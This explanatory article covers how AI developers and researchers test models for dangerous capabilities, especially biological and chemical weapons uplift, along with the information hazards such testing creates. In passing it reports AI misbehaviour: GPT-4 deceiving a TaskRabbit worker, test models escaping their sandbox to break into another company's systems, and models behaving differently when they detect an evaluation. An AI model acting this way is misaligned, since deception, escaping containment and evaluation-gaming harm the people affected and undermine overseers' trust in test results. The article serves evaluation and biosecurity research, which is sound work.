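# Testing AI for dangerous capabilities without causing the harm

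## What the tests look for and how a test can itself do harm

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help someone do, something that could cause severe harm. For example, it may test whether the model can break into computer systems, copy itself onto new machines without human help, or help build a biological or chemical weapon. In a mild version, testers give the model textbook biology questions and compare its score with a graduate student's, as a first indication of whether the model needs further testing. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind run these tests on their most capable models, often before release, and so do government institutes and independent groups.

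*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes whether a model is able to cause extreme harm (roughly, tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage) from whether it is inclined to. Dangerous-capability evaluations test only ability. As a rule of thumb, the paper therefore recommends treating a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm if somebody misused it or it pursued goals nobody intended. It lists nine such abilities, including deception, persuasion and political strategy. AI developers have concentrated on fewer. According to *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, tests typically cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, and AI research that a model carries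 out on its own. Some developers also test for deception.

CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 primer from a Washington think tank, calls a skill dangerous only if it weakens a real obstacle on a credible path to harm, however impressive it is. For example, a model that can write large amounts of propaganda gives little help to a user who has no audience, but more to one who already owns a television station. A test result can therefore be interpreted only relative to a particular kind of person and what that person could already do.

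### The vocabulary

An issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum sorts most biology tests into three types: benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks that testers can repeat on any model; red-teaming, in which people probe the model interactively; and controlled studies of human participants. The table gives the working terms with everyday examples.

| Term | Meaning | Harmless example |
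|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | Searching for failures or harmful abilities by acting as an adversary would, usually adapting as the test goes on | A tester tries one wording after another to get a homework helper to write the whole essay |
| Uplift | How much better a person does at a harmful task with the model than with other resources such as the internet | With baking in place of the harmful task: a beginner's cake earns 7 points with a chatbot's help and 5 with recipe websites |
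| Uplift study | An experiment that compares people working with a model to people working without it | Forty beginners bake the same cake, half of them with a chatbot |
| Proxy task | A safer task that stands in for a dangerous one because testers think it needs the same abilities | A learner driver brakes for a traffic cone, not for a child |
| Sandbox | A computing environment meant to keep a model's actions away from all other systems | A copy of a web shop on an unconnected machine, where no order reaches a warehouse |
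| Capture-the-flag challenge | A hacking exercise in which the solver must retrieve a hidden piece of text from a target system | A pupil finds the words "well done" inside a practice website that the teacher built |
| Cyber range | A simulated network of several machines, built for practising or testing attacks | A mock office with five computers and invented staff |
| Reduced-safeguard model | A model that testers examine without some of the refusals, filters or monitoring of its public version | A school chatbot with its swear-word filter off |
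| Scope | The systems and actions that a test permits | "These three practice machines, and nothing else" |
| Transcript | The record of a model's reasoning, messages and actions during a run | The saved log of a model booking an imaginary train ticket |
| Coordinated disclosure | Telling the maker of a product about a security flaw privately, so that the maker can fix it before the public hears of it | A customer who can see strangers' orders on a shop's website writes to the shop and keeps quiet until the repair |

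### Who runs the tests and what depends on them

Developers test their own models, and Shevlane and colleagues saw no substitute for this because insiders know the design and have deeper access than outsiders. The Frontier Model Forum reports that most developers keep the testing team separate from the team that builds the model, and some contract specialists to red-team the model or judge the results. The Forum's brief also lists published biological tests from outside the companies, and research groups such as RAND and SecureBio have published tests. The British and American government AI safety institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 model before its release in 2024. Before GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude were widely released, the evaluations team of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, tested whether they could spread on their own.

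Under the scheme that Shevlane and colleagues proposed, a worrying test result could lead a developer to delay or pause a training run, block or narrow a release, tighten security around the model, or warn other developers and regulators. Several companies have since written frameworks that name in advance the abilities they would consider intolerable without safeguards. The tests then show whether a model has any of these abilities, and a designated person with the authority to make the go/no-go decision accepts formal responsibility for the remaining risk.

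Developers usually test a model more thoroughly the more they suspect it is dangerous. The Frontier Model Forum describes a comparison with older models, which takes only days and is often enough for a model that is less capable than the leading ones. If the comparison is inconclusive, testers look at specific bottlenecks, which are skills that experts believe would-be attackers now lack and would need to cause serious harm. The most demanding tests simulate a large part of an attack from beginning to end, and developers don't have the resources to run them on every model.

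Tests for dangerous capabilities give a lower bound on what a model can do, but someone deciding whether to release it needs an upper bound. Critics object that the tests only approximate the harm and may underrate a model, because somebody may later find a better way of prompting it. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) replies that results should be read as lower bounds, with a margin of safety added. It also gives this as a reason to test models before adding safeguards, so as to prepare for the worst case. This advice seems right, but the size of the margin is a guess, so adding it does not produce an upper bound. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) acknowledges that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful ability. The natural response is to make the tests harder and more lifelike, but this can make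 the tests themselves dangerous.

### Harm during the run, and harm from what people learn

Many evaluations expose the model to people or systems outside the laboratory, so the test itself can affect them. Shevlane and colleagues give a small example from the tests of GPT-4, in which the model wrote deceptive messages that went to a worker on TaskRabbit, a marketplace for odd jobs. They also warn that a badly managed test of self-proliferation "could end in actual proliferation". In a similar case, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that models in an internal cybersecurity test had left their isolated environment and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, as CSIS recounts.

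A test can also do harm by producing or spreading knowledge, even if the model never touches anything beyond its sandbox. Shevlane and colleagues named four carriers:

- Results, which may show that a new kind of attack works and so attract investment in it.
- Question sets, because somebody else could train a model on them.
- Elicitation techniques, meaning the prompts and extra training with which testers bring out an ability that the model does not show by default.
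- Models that researchers have deliberately trained to be dangerous in order to study them. Where that takes original research, the authors compare it to gain-of-function work in virology, in which scientists give a pathogen new abilities so as to understand it.

Full test transcripts help outside evaluators check a developer's claims and catch bad methods, but *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) notes that more detailed transcripts might reveal more hazardous information.

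The two kinds of harm call for different precautions. Isolating the model and being able to shut it down quickly help against an attack on a real computer. They don't stop dangerous knowledge from spreading through a report, because the testers themselves take that knowledge outside the test, and nobody can retract it afterwards. But knowledge harms no one until a person with bad intentions finds it and can use it, so the harm is much harder to estimate.

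Another reason to keep test questions secret is that questions that circulate online can end up in a model's training data. A good score then shows only that the model has seen the questions before. Shevlane and colleagues therefore suggest keeping some tests private regardless of the risk from attackers.

### Information hazards

The standard term for the second kind of harm, "information hazard", comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Information Hazards* (2011) defines it as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. A low-stakes example is the answer key to next week's exam, which is correct and would ruin the exam if it leaked. Bostrom's definition excludes false information, although that can also do harm.

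He sorted these hazards partly by the form in which the information travels, and three of those forms matter for testing. A *data hazard* comes from specific information, such as a blueprint. An *idea hazard* comes from a general idea, which may be all that a well-prepared person needs. Sometimes just showing that something is possible makes others more likely to try it and succeed. An *attention hazard* comes from pointing at something that is already public. There are countless ways of doing harm, so anyone who singles out the most potent ones shortens an adversary's long search.

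In testing, a question set with expert answers would be a data hazard, and an announcement that a model had completed a dangerous task would be an idea hazard. The attention hazard is the most uncomfortable of the three for people who work on safety, because a public list of the abilities they fear most can also serve as a ranking for attackers. Bostrom noted that the better defenders focus on their worst weaknesses, the more useful their conclusions become to an enemy. The fact that information is already on the internet is therefore a weaker defence of publishing it than it sounds.

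He also described an *enemy hazard*, the risk that an opponent grows stronger by getting information, and observed that one's own research can create this risk. For example, a military laboratory's weapon designs can leak, and its own side may then face those weapons in the next war. A testing team that develops a better way to draw out a model's hacking skill takes a similar risk.

This is not an argument for secrecy, and Bostrom did not make one. Clumsy attempts to suppress information draw attention to its value, and secrecy benefits the insiders who hold the secret and encourages corruption. He thought the best response to an information hazard is often to carry on as if it did not exist. Where some response is necessary, one option is to put less effort into discovering the information. His typology classifies hazards without weighing them, and he expressly left open how common or serious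 they are.

### The search for toxic molecules

The clearest illustration involved software that designs molecules, not a chatbot. Spiez Laboratory, a Swiss government institute, helps run a conference on scientific advances that might affect the treaties against chemical and biological weapons. For the 2021 meeting, the organisers invited Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American drug-discovery company, to speak about misuse of its technology. Fabio Urbina, Sean Ekins and their colleagues took the company's software, which normally steers away from toxicity, and had it search for toxic molecules instead. In less than six hours it listed 40,000, including known chemical weapons and new molecules that it predicted to be even deadlier.

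The list was hazardous as soon as it existed. According to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*, Urbina and Ekins wondered whether they had crossed an ethical line just by running the program, and they decided neither to narrow the list down by computer nor to test any substance on it. The bioethicist Paul Root Wolpe thought they were exactly right, because their duty was to go no further once they had shown that the threat was plausible. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons programmes, pointed out that stopping there left open whether the threat was achievable in practice. Past programmes have repeatedly found that what looks possible in theory fails when tried, so she considered it premature to base new regulation on the experiment.

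Later assessments of the experiment have been measured. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a 2026 review, holds that it showed how easily someone could redirect such software, but not that the molecules were toxic, since nobody made any. *Assessing emerging technologies from an arms control perspective* (Brackmann, Gemünden and colleagues, 2022), written from the organisers' side, describes the work as a wake-up call but cautions that existing chemical weapons remain an easier option than novel ones.

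The team published a commentary in 2022 and withheld the operational details. In the slides *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*, Ekins recalls that Spiez Laboratory approved the text before submission and that the journal's editor and reviewers then cut more than the team already had. These precautions addressed the data hazard. They could not address the hazard of spreading the idea, which was the whole point of publishing, or the hazard of drawing attention to it, which newspapers and broadcasters in several countries did. The same publicity brought the team to the White House and to arms-control bodies, so it had benefits as well as risks. Ekins still asks whether the work should have happened at all.

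### Realism against safety

The disagreement between Wolpe and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley recurs in almost every dangerous-capability evaluation. Testers learn more from a test that comes closer to the real harm, but they also take a greater risk.

The safest tests are written questions. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) describes one widely used set, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, whose makers filtered out sensitive content before release so that it "measures the hazard without instantiating it". Such a set doesn't test whether a model can use tools and carry out a plan with many steps. A full rehearsal of an attack would show nearly everything testers want to know, but it is not an option. The Frontier Model Forum points to legal as well as safety obstacles, and says that even the most realistic tests often fall back on proxies. CSIS adds that safe tests cannot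 perfectly reproduce settings such as advanced laboratories and military systems, and that they should not do so after the recent containment failures.

Artificial tests have also become less trustworthy because some models can now tell an evaluation from real use and change their behaviour accordingly, as AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* records.

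How much danger realism adds depends on the test. Adding machines to a cyber range makes it more lifelike without making it more likely to affect a real network, as long as the range stays isolated. Biology tests have less room to add realism safely, because past a certain point it requires real materials. Greater realism can also lower the estimate of risk, since an uplift study may give its participants a laboratory, supplies and a clearly stated goal, which an actual attacker would have to find alone.

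A team planning a test meets these problems in roughly this order. It chooses proxy tasks, decides whether to study people as well as the model, and may break an ability such as self-replication into steps to test separately. It then sets up a sandbox and often uses a model with reduced safeguards, because a refusal can hide an ability. The team checks the set-up and scope before the run, monitors the model while it works, and needs to know beforehand who will stop it and how. Afterwards, the team must decide whom to tell about the results, the transcripts and any real flaw it has found in someone's software.

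## Proxy tasks for biological and chemical weapons capability

Testers choose proxy tasks for biological and chemical weapons by working backwards from the attack they fear. They describe who might attempt it, divide the work into stages, look for the bottlenecks at each stage, and choose harmless tasks that match those bottlenecks. Choosing the tasks is the hard step, because they must measure more than general skill in biology without turning the test into instructions for making a weapon.

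### Dividing the threat into stages

The Frontier Model Forum divides the creation of a biological threat into six stages. The first five are settling on an idea, designing the agent, acquiring materials and equipment, building the weapon and releasing it. The sixth, amplification, covers ways to worsen the consequences without changing the weapon, such as manipulating the public at the same time. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar chain, but its middle stages form a loop in which the attacker designs, builds, tests and learns from the result until something works. For chemical weapons, it lists five stages, from obtaining ingredients, through making and purifying the substance, to transporting and using it.

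Testers can use such a description to see where a model's help might matter and which stages a test leaves out. For instance, Li and colleagues wrote questions for most of the biological chain, but on the release of a pandemic pathogen they covered only the history of past attacks, because they considered the subject too sensitive. A model's total score on their benchmark is therefore weak evidence of its ability at that stage.

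Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues (2025) propose a much finer breakdown in *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models*. Their framework, which so far covers only bacteria, has five levels: broad categories of activity, elements of each category, tasks within each element, queries someone doing the task might have, and prompts, the exact words typed into the model. If the project were opening a bakery, production might be a category, bread an element, and choosing an oven a task. A query might be which ovens suit a small shop, and the prompt would be the sentence the baker types. Testers can then add up the results for each task or category to see where the model helps most.

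Ackerman and colleagues mainly complain that the long lists of unconnected questions in earlier benchmarks can mislead. A model might fail three-quarters of the questions on practical know-how and still be dangerous if the quarter it got right covered one whole task. This is a good objection to reporting a single percentage, but it is less fair to how Li and colleagues chose their questions, since they did start from stages. Ackerman and colleagues also point out that a state programme and a small group of extremists would ask a model quite different things, and that parts of an attack, such as choosing a target or avoiding detection, aren't biology. As far as they know, nobody who writes these benchmarks has planned or carried out a biological attack, so every staged description, including theirs, relies on past cases and deduction.

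### Four kinds of biological test

The Frontier Model Forum sorts biological evaluations by method, and also by what they examine:

- *Scientific knowledge*: general biological facts and concepts.
- *Scientific reasoning*: research skills, such as reviewing the literature or interpreting a chart.
- *Hazardous biological knowledge*: detailed knowledge that a particular stage of an attack would require, including the practical know-how for putting right what goes wrong.
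- *Automated processes*: whether the model can carry out a step itself, with software or laboratory equipment, as well as explain it.

The Forum doesn't rank these, but each tends to be closer to the feared outcome than the one before. Of the four best-known tests, LAB-Bench mostly measures scientific reasoning, the WMDP benchmark and the Virology Capabilities Test measure hazardous knowledge, and ABC-Bench measures automated processes. Developers usually run such tests before they add safeguards. They can also run them afterwards to see what the safeguards fail to block, which the Forum calls a safeguard evaluation.

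### Ordinary research: LAB-Bench

The safest way to estimate whether a model could help with dangerous biology is to test it on ordinary biology. FutureHouse, a research organisation in San Francisco, published LAB-Bench in 2024 to measure how useful models are as research assistants. Its multiple-choice questions cover finding results in scientific papers, reading figures and tables, looking things up in databases, working with DNA sequences, and spotting mistakes in laboratory instructions. For the questions about mistakes, FutureHouse added an error to published instructions. The material was general and already public, so there was little hazardous information to screen out.

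AI developers have since reported LAB-Bench scores as evidence about weapons risk. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Ho and Berg (2025) doubt that the scores are strong evidence. FutureHouse did not design the test to measure dangerous abilities, and a real attacker could look up the correct instructions, so it is unclear what finding a planted error shows about that risk.

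The test has also become too easy. Laurent, Bou and colleagues (2026) note in *LABBench2* that models have scored near the maximum, or above humans, on several of its parts. Their replacement test has more than 1,900 tasks. Contracted experts with doctorates, or working towards them, wrote most of the questions about scientific literature, and reviewers checked that only the intended source contained the answer. Models must now write out most answers instead of choosing from a list. Where a task has many correct solutions, such as designing a piece of DNA, a program checks whether the model's design would work.

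Scores on the new test were 26 to 46 percentage points lower than on the old one, depending on the model and the type of task. Laurent and colleagues attribute the drop to the new test's written answers and more realistic setting. The old test was easier, so high scores on it overstated the models' research skills.

### Questions that stop short of the hazard: WMDP

Li and colleagues wanted a test of hazardous knowledge that any researcher could use. The questions would be public, so the team wrote them about knowledge close to the hazard. Some concern a *precursor*, which a person would have to understand before starting the dangerous work. Others concern a *neighbour*, a less sensitive topic in the same field, or a *component*, one part of the whole. If the hazard were knowing how to open a particular bank's safe, a precursor question would be about how locks work, a neighbour question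 about a different safe, and a component question about drills.

Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions, at a cost of more than $200,000, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one. The launch paper reports 4,157 questions, with 1,520 on biology, 412 on chemistry and the rest on hacking. Researchers now use a somewhat smaller set, with 1,273 questions on biology and 408 on chemistry, according to Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026). Each question has four possible answers, so a program can grade the responses.

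To screen the questions, the team immediately dropped any that experts flagged as sensitive. Two more experts judged every biology and chemistry question, because most of the concern was about those subjects. The team also checked the set against American export controls with help from outside lawyers.

Li and colleagues then used 122 of the biology questions they had removed to test whether the public questions were a fair proxy for the sensitive ones. If the proxy was fair, a model should do about equally well on both sets. They tested two models before and after "unlearning", which is retraining meant to remove chosen knowledge. The scores on the two sets were similar each time.

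This was a clever way to use material that they could not publish, but it supports only a narrow conclusion. The comparison covers only two models, and the agreement shows that the two sets test similar knowledge, not that either predicts what a person could do with a model's help. Li and colleagues are more confident drawing conclusions from low scores than from high ones, because a model that doesn't know the facts probably can't help much, while one that knows them may still be unable to combine them into a plan.

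The benchmark was also meant to test unlearning methods, and researchers still use it for that, as in *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026). Ho and Berg find that many of its questions resemble a science quiz. The unlearning purpose may explain why, as the question writers may not have been mainly trying to measure practical laboratory skill.

### Troubleshooting: the Virology Capabilities Test

Experiments often fail, and much of an experienced scientist's value lies in knowing why. SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety, two American non-profits, built the Virology Capabilities Test around this skill. According to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025), a commentary by people involved in the work, 57 expert virologists helped develop the test's 322 questions. Many include images, and many are based on practical problems from the contributors' own experiments.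 The trade site eWeek reports that the writers aimed for questions that a web search would not easily answer, and that experts checked the answers.

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) notes that the test excludes explicitly hazardous material. The questions cover problems that arise in legitimate research, but the ability to solve them would be just as useful to someone with bad intentions. Troubleshooting is an attractive proxy because the skill is close to the one that testers worry about, while the answer to any single question gives an attacker very little. The test's makers still keep the question set private.

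SecureBio has produced companion tests in the same form, including one on molecular biology. Another, the Human Pathogens Capabilities Test, covers practical work with pathogens that biosecurity experts consider a high priority, so its questions are more sensitive.

On the virology test, the model sees four to ten statements and gets credit only if it selects all the true ones and no others. Four statements allow 16 possible selections, so a blind guess succeeds about 6% of the time. Ten statements allow 1,024, which lowers the chance to about 0.1%. On WMDP, a blind guess is right 25% of the time. A score of 25% would therefore be no better than guessing on WMDP, but slightly better than the average expert's score on the virology test.

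### Doing the work: ABC-Bench

*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at SecureBio and Active Site, goes beyond written questions with three "agentic" tasks. The model gets programming tools, and for some tasks web search, and works on its own until it submits a result. In one task it designs short pieces of DNA that would join into a longer one. In another it writes the code for a laboratory robot that does the joining. The third concerns the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders to catch dangerous sequences.

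Each task corresponds to a step on a possible route to a hazardous DNA sequence, and the benchmark does not test the other steps. A program gives the model credit for each fixed criterion its work meets. This makes the test fast and repeatable, two of the principles Liu and colleagues list for such benchmarks. They also ask for precisely described human comparisons and as few information hazards as possible.

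In a real-laboratory version of the robot task, OpenAI's o4-mini-high model wrote code for a robot working with a supplier's standard kit and harmless DNA. A human assistant ran the code and passed any error messages back to the model, which then corrected its mistakes. All three trials produced the right DNA. The simulated version of the test had understated the model's ability, probably because the model did not always use the simulator to check its work.

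Liu and colleagues acknowledge that describing such tasks at all draws attention to them. They withheld the prompt for the task about suppliers' checks and argue that the benchmark tests abilities already documented in the public literature. This argument only partly fits their results section, where they write that nobody has published a method for the task about suppliers' checks, which made withholding that prompt more important.

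Another difficulty with the same task was that GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 refused it every time. This is reassuring about their safeguards but leaves their ability unknown, and Liu and colleagues exclude refused attempts from the averages.

### Reading the scores

The table compares experts with an earlier and a later model on each test, as far as published figures allow. It omits the most capable models of late 2026, so it probably understates what the best models can now do.

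| Test | Experts | Earlier model | Later model | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAB-Bench, mistakes in instructions | 79% | No figure | o3: 78% | AI Frontiers |
| WMDP, biology | 60% | Yi-34B: 76% | Llama 4 Maverick: 86% | AI Frontiers (experts), Li and colleagues, Meta |
| WMDP, chemistry | No figure | No figure | Llama 4 Maverick: 77% | Meta |
| Virology Capabilities Test | 22% | o3: 44% | gpt-oss-120b: 41% (text-only questions) | Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*; Meta |
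| ABC-Bench, DNA design | 33% | Claude Sonnet 4: 96% | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview: 94% | Liu and colleagues |
| ABC-Bench, suppliers' checks | 22% | Claude Sonnet 4: 39% | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview: 78% | Liu and colleagues |
| ABC-Bench, laboratory robot | 20% | Claude Sonnet 4: 51% | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview: 100% | Liu and colleagues |

A freely downloadable model already scored above the experts on WMDP when the benchmark came out in 2024, so outscoring experts on it can hardly mark the point at which models become dangerous. The virology result is more striking because the experts answered questions in their own specialities and o3 still did better than about 94% of them, though it got more than half of the questions wrong. The rise of open models also matters, because anyone can download them and remove their safeguards. Reflection AI reports that open models score 48% to 61% on the Human Pathogens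 Capabilities Test, where experts average 31%.

A model's score depends heavily on the form of the answers. Meta's private test of laboratory know-how includes some questions with one correct answer and others with several. Four open models scored 70% to 77% on the first kind and 29% to 42% on the second. Both kinds cover the same subject, so much of the gap probably comes from the format. Percentages from different tests are therefore not directly comparable, and even a comparison with experts depends on what the experts had to do.

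Experts answering the SecureBio question sets had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use anything except AI models and colleagues, according to *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026). In a real laboratory, scientists would often ask a colleague first. For ABC-Bench, Liu and colleagues paid biologists $200 a task and gave them up to five hours for each. The results of 9 to 13 people counted for each task. All had programming experience, but some made coding errors, and biologists would normally do two of the tasks with ready-made design software or by hand. The low expert scores therefore partly reflect the biologists' programming skill, and they exaggerate the model's lead in biology.

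AI Frontiers makes a different criticism of expert comparisons. Some companies set their thresholds for concern so high that a practising virologist would fall below them, even though virologists plainly have enough skill to do serious harm. The criticism is fair for any threshold based only on whether a model beats the best previous model. But a model with an expert's score doesn't necessarily have an expert's abilities, because a written test leaves out the physical work. Chan and colleagues caution that such scores do not establish that anyone could complete a whole experiment.

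### Public and restricted question sets

Meta sorts its biological tests into public ones, private ones about dual-use skills, and private ones about high-risk work. WMDP and LAB-Bench belong to the public group and the Virology Capabilities Test to the dual-use group. The high-risk group includes the Human Pathogens Capabilities Test and two tests that Meta developed with outside experts. For one of these two, the experts chose 15 low-risk organisms that resemble dangerous ones in relevant ways, wrote 60 sets of laboratory instructions for them, and turned these into 400 multiple-choice questions. Meta keeps the questions private even though the organisms are low-risk, because the work is so similar to work with dangerous ones.

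Anyone can run a public test, so its results can be compared between companies and over time. Outsiders can also read the questions and judge whether they measure anything relevant, as Ho and Berg did. But the writers have to leave out the most sensitive material, and the questions get copied elsewhere. Some participants in the study by Zhang and colleagues came across LAB-Bench questions posted in full online, where they could also end up in a model's training data. Public tests have also quickly become less useful. By June 2025, Ho and Berg judged that LAB-Bench and WMDP could no longer distinguish between leading models, while the Virology Capabilities Test still could. But the virology test was newer and much harder, so keeping its questions private may have had little to do with the difference.

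Restricted tests can resemble the threat more closely and are less likely to leak, but readers must trust results reported by companies that have some incentive to play down the danger. Ho and Berg cite an experiment in Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4, in which people working without the model scored 25%. The company set its threshold for significant additional risk at five times that score, which would be 125%, and did not explain how the scale worked. Some secrecy is reasonable, but it is hard to see how knowing the range of possible scores would help an attacker. Companies also rarely run their private tests on each other's models, so readers often cannot tell which of two models is more capable.

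A compromise seems better than either extreme. An independent organisation can keep the questions private, publish a description of the test and expert scores, and let several developers use it. The Virology Capabilities Test roughly follows this approach, which keeps the questions away from attackers and, with luck, out of training data, while allowing results to be compared.

The field depends on a few test writers. SecureBio staff helped write WMDP, the Virology Capabilities Test, ABC-Bench, and the tests on molecular biology and human pathogens. If they misunderstand part of the threat, the same mistake will appear in the safety reports of every company that uses their tests, and it will be harder to notice because the reports agree.

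## Uplift studies and what a result on a proxy task shows

A written test can show that a model can give correct advice on fixing a failing experiment, but not that a person who asks it for help will get any further. An uplift study tests whether people get further with the model's help than without it. Researchers have published few such studies on weapons-related tasks, and most of those are small.

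### How an uplift study works

Researchers recruit people who resemble the attackers they worry about, usually novices, and assign them at random to two groups. Both groups can search the internet, and one can also use the model. Random assignment should make the groups about equally skilled and motivated, so a large difference in their results probably comes from the model. The group without the model provides the baseline, since most people can make some progress with a search engine.

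Without a comparison group, people have to estimate uplift by judgement, and their estimates differ. When Anthropic had experts try its Claude Mythos 5.1 model in 2026, two chemistry experts rated its help as comparable to consulting a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0 on the same 0-to-4 scale.

The task has to be harmless. In the cheaper kind of study, participants only write a plan, and experts mark it against a rubric that lists what a workable plan must contain. In the other kind, participants do laboratory work with harmless organisms. Markers should not know which group produced the results, because a marker who expects the model to help may be more generous to the people who had it. Researchers cannot hide from participants whether they have a chatbot, though, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this knowledge alone may affect how well people do.

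### Plans on paper and tasks on a computer

In the first sizeable uplift studies, OpenAI gave 100 people written research tasks related to biological threats, and RAND had 15 teams plan attacks. Neither study found a statistically significant difference (one too large to explain easily by chance) between participants with and without access to an AI model. Chan and colleagues describe OpenAI's result for GPT-4 as at most a mild gain.

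Anthropic's trials of weapons-acquisition planning found more uplift. Participants drafted a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and graders scored it. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) collects the results. In one trial, people using Claude Opus 4 scored 2.5 times as high as people with only the internet. The ratio was 1.7 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 1.5 for the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but only the Opus 4 result was significant. In an earlier trial of the same kind, the ratio for Claude 3.7 Sonnet was 2.1, which was significant. Because the model and the type of task were the same, the gap between 2.1 and 1.5 gives some idea of how much these ratios vary between trials. Vaccaro and colleagues found no published number of participants for either trial.

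Anthropic has since moved to harder tasks and more skilled people. To test Claude Mythos Preview, it gave PhD-level biologists with no weapons expertise 16 hours to write a complete laboratory plan for producing a virus from synthetic DNA. The rubric listed 18 critical mistakes, any of which would make the procedure fail. The 12 people using a version of Mythos Preview with reduced safeguards made 4.3 of these mistakes on average, and the 10 using the older Claude Opus 4.6 made 6.6. The Mythos Preview group also did significantly better than six people with only the internet. But even the best plan contained two critical mistakes, and Anthropic had said it would consider the result notable only if the average fell below 1.8.

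Groups this small can produce odd results. People who used Claude Opus 4.5 in a previous trial averaged 5.6 critical mistakes, fewer than those who used its successor. Anthropic notes that the Opus 4.5 group had four days to use their 16 hours, while the later groups had three.

In a second trial, ten biologists used Mythos Preview to devise a catastrophic scenario. Outside graders found no plan that had both substantial help from the model and a good chance of success. They also noticed that the model sometimes elaborated on participants' unworkable ideas without pointing out the problems. Anthropic reports no comparison group for this trial, so it is closer to red-teaming than to an uplift study.

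For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic tried a defensive task. Five biologists, each paired with an expert in using AI models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Two of the teams included plant disease specialists. The graders could not reliably tell the specialists' plans from the others, and the best non-specialist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. The task is an attractive proxy because a leaked plan would do little harm. But no team worked without the model for comparison. Seven of nine participants said they could not have completed the task without it, but that is their opinion and does not measure uplift.

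Reflection AI used a different comparison group in a small trial reported in November 2026. It compared novices using its Beam model with novices using Kimi K3, a Chinese model that was already available. Both groups wrote plans, which graders checked for 14 elements that a successful plan would need. Fewer people in the Beam group scored above zero, and the group's best score was lower. This comparison shows whether releasing Beam would add to an existing risk, which is reasonable to ask before a release, but it does not show that either model is safe. If each developer accepts a small increase in risk over the last model released, the increases will add up.

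The largest published gain comes from work that people can do entirely on a computer. Zhang and colleagues recruited 57 novices. Ten without a scientific background answered written questions over two months, alternating between working with and without models. The other 47 had programming experience, and each typically did one longer task, either with or without models. Participants with access could use several companies' models and check one against another, as an attacker could. They were 4.16 times as accurate as participants without models (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also outscored experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. The effect is large, but all the answers to the written questions came from ten people, which is weaker evidence than the same number of answers from a hundred people.

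### Novices in a laboratory

The most important study of physical work is a trial that Active Site, an American non-profit, ran in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the largest and longest of its kind. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had almost no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks they could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory in Massachusetts. Active Site randomly assigned 77 of them to a group that could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, and the other 76 to a group that could use only the internet.

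The five tasks ranged from measuring small amounts of liquid to growing cells, joining pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. Staff told the participants what to achieve but not how, and they had to choose the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. Two couriers who took no part in the grading collected the samples and mixed the two groups' samples together, so the graders could not tell whose work they were assessing. The main measure, which the researchers registered in advance, was the share of participants who completed all three central tasks: growing cells, joining DNA and producing the virus.

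Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), and five of the 76 without (6.6%). The difference was nowhere near significant.

This doesn't establish that the models were useless, because so few people succeeded in either group. The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The models could therefore have cut the success rate by three quarters or multiplied it by more than two and a half. The team had planned the trial assuming success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. Given the success rate observed in the internet group, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success (a rise in the success rate from about 7% to 12%).

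Other measures suggested some benefit. About 69% of the people with models succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of those without, a difference just short of statistical significance. Those with models also succeeded about six days sooner. The researchers divided the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of them, a larger share of the model group completed the step. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the fact because so few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the measure they registered.

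Most forecasters had expected more uplift. Before the results came out, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 people with strong forecasting records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. According to Hong and colleagues, the forecasts were 12% without models and 27% with them, so the forecasters also overestimated what novices could do with the internet alone. A co-author of the trial, writing for METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reports that the result led several people to lower their estimates of the risk somewhat. It also provided a baseline for novices' ability, which experts had disagreed about.

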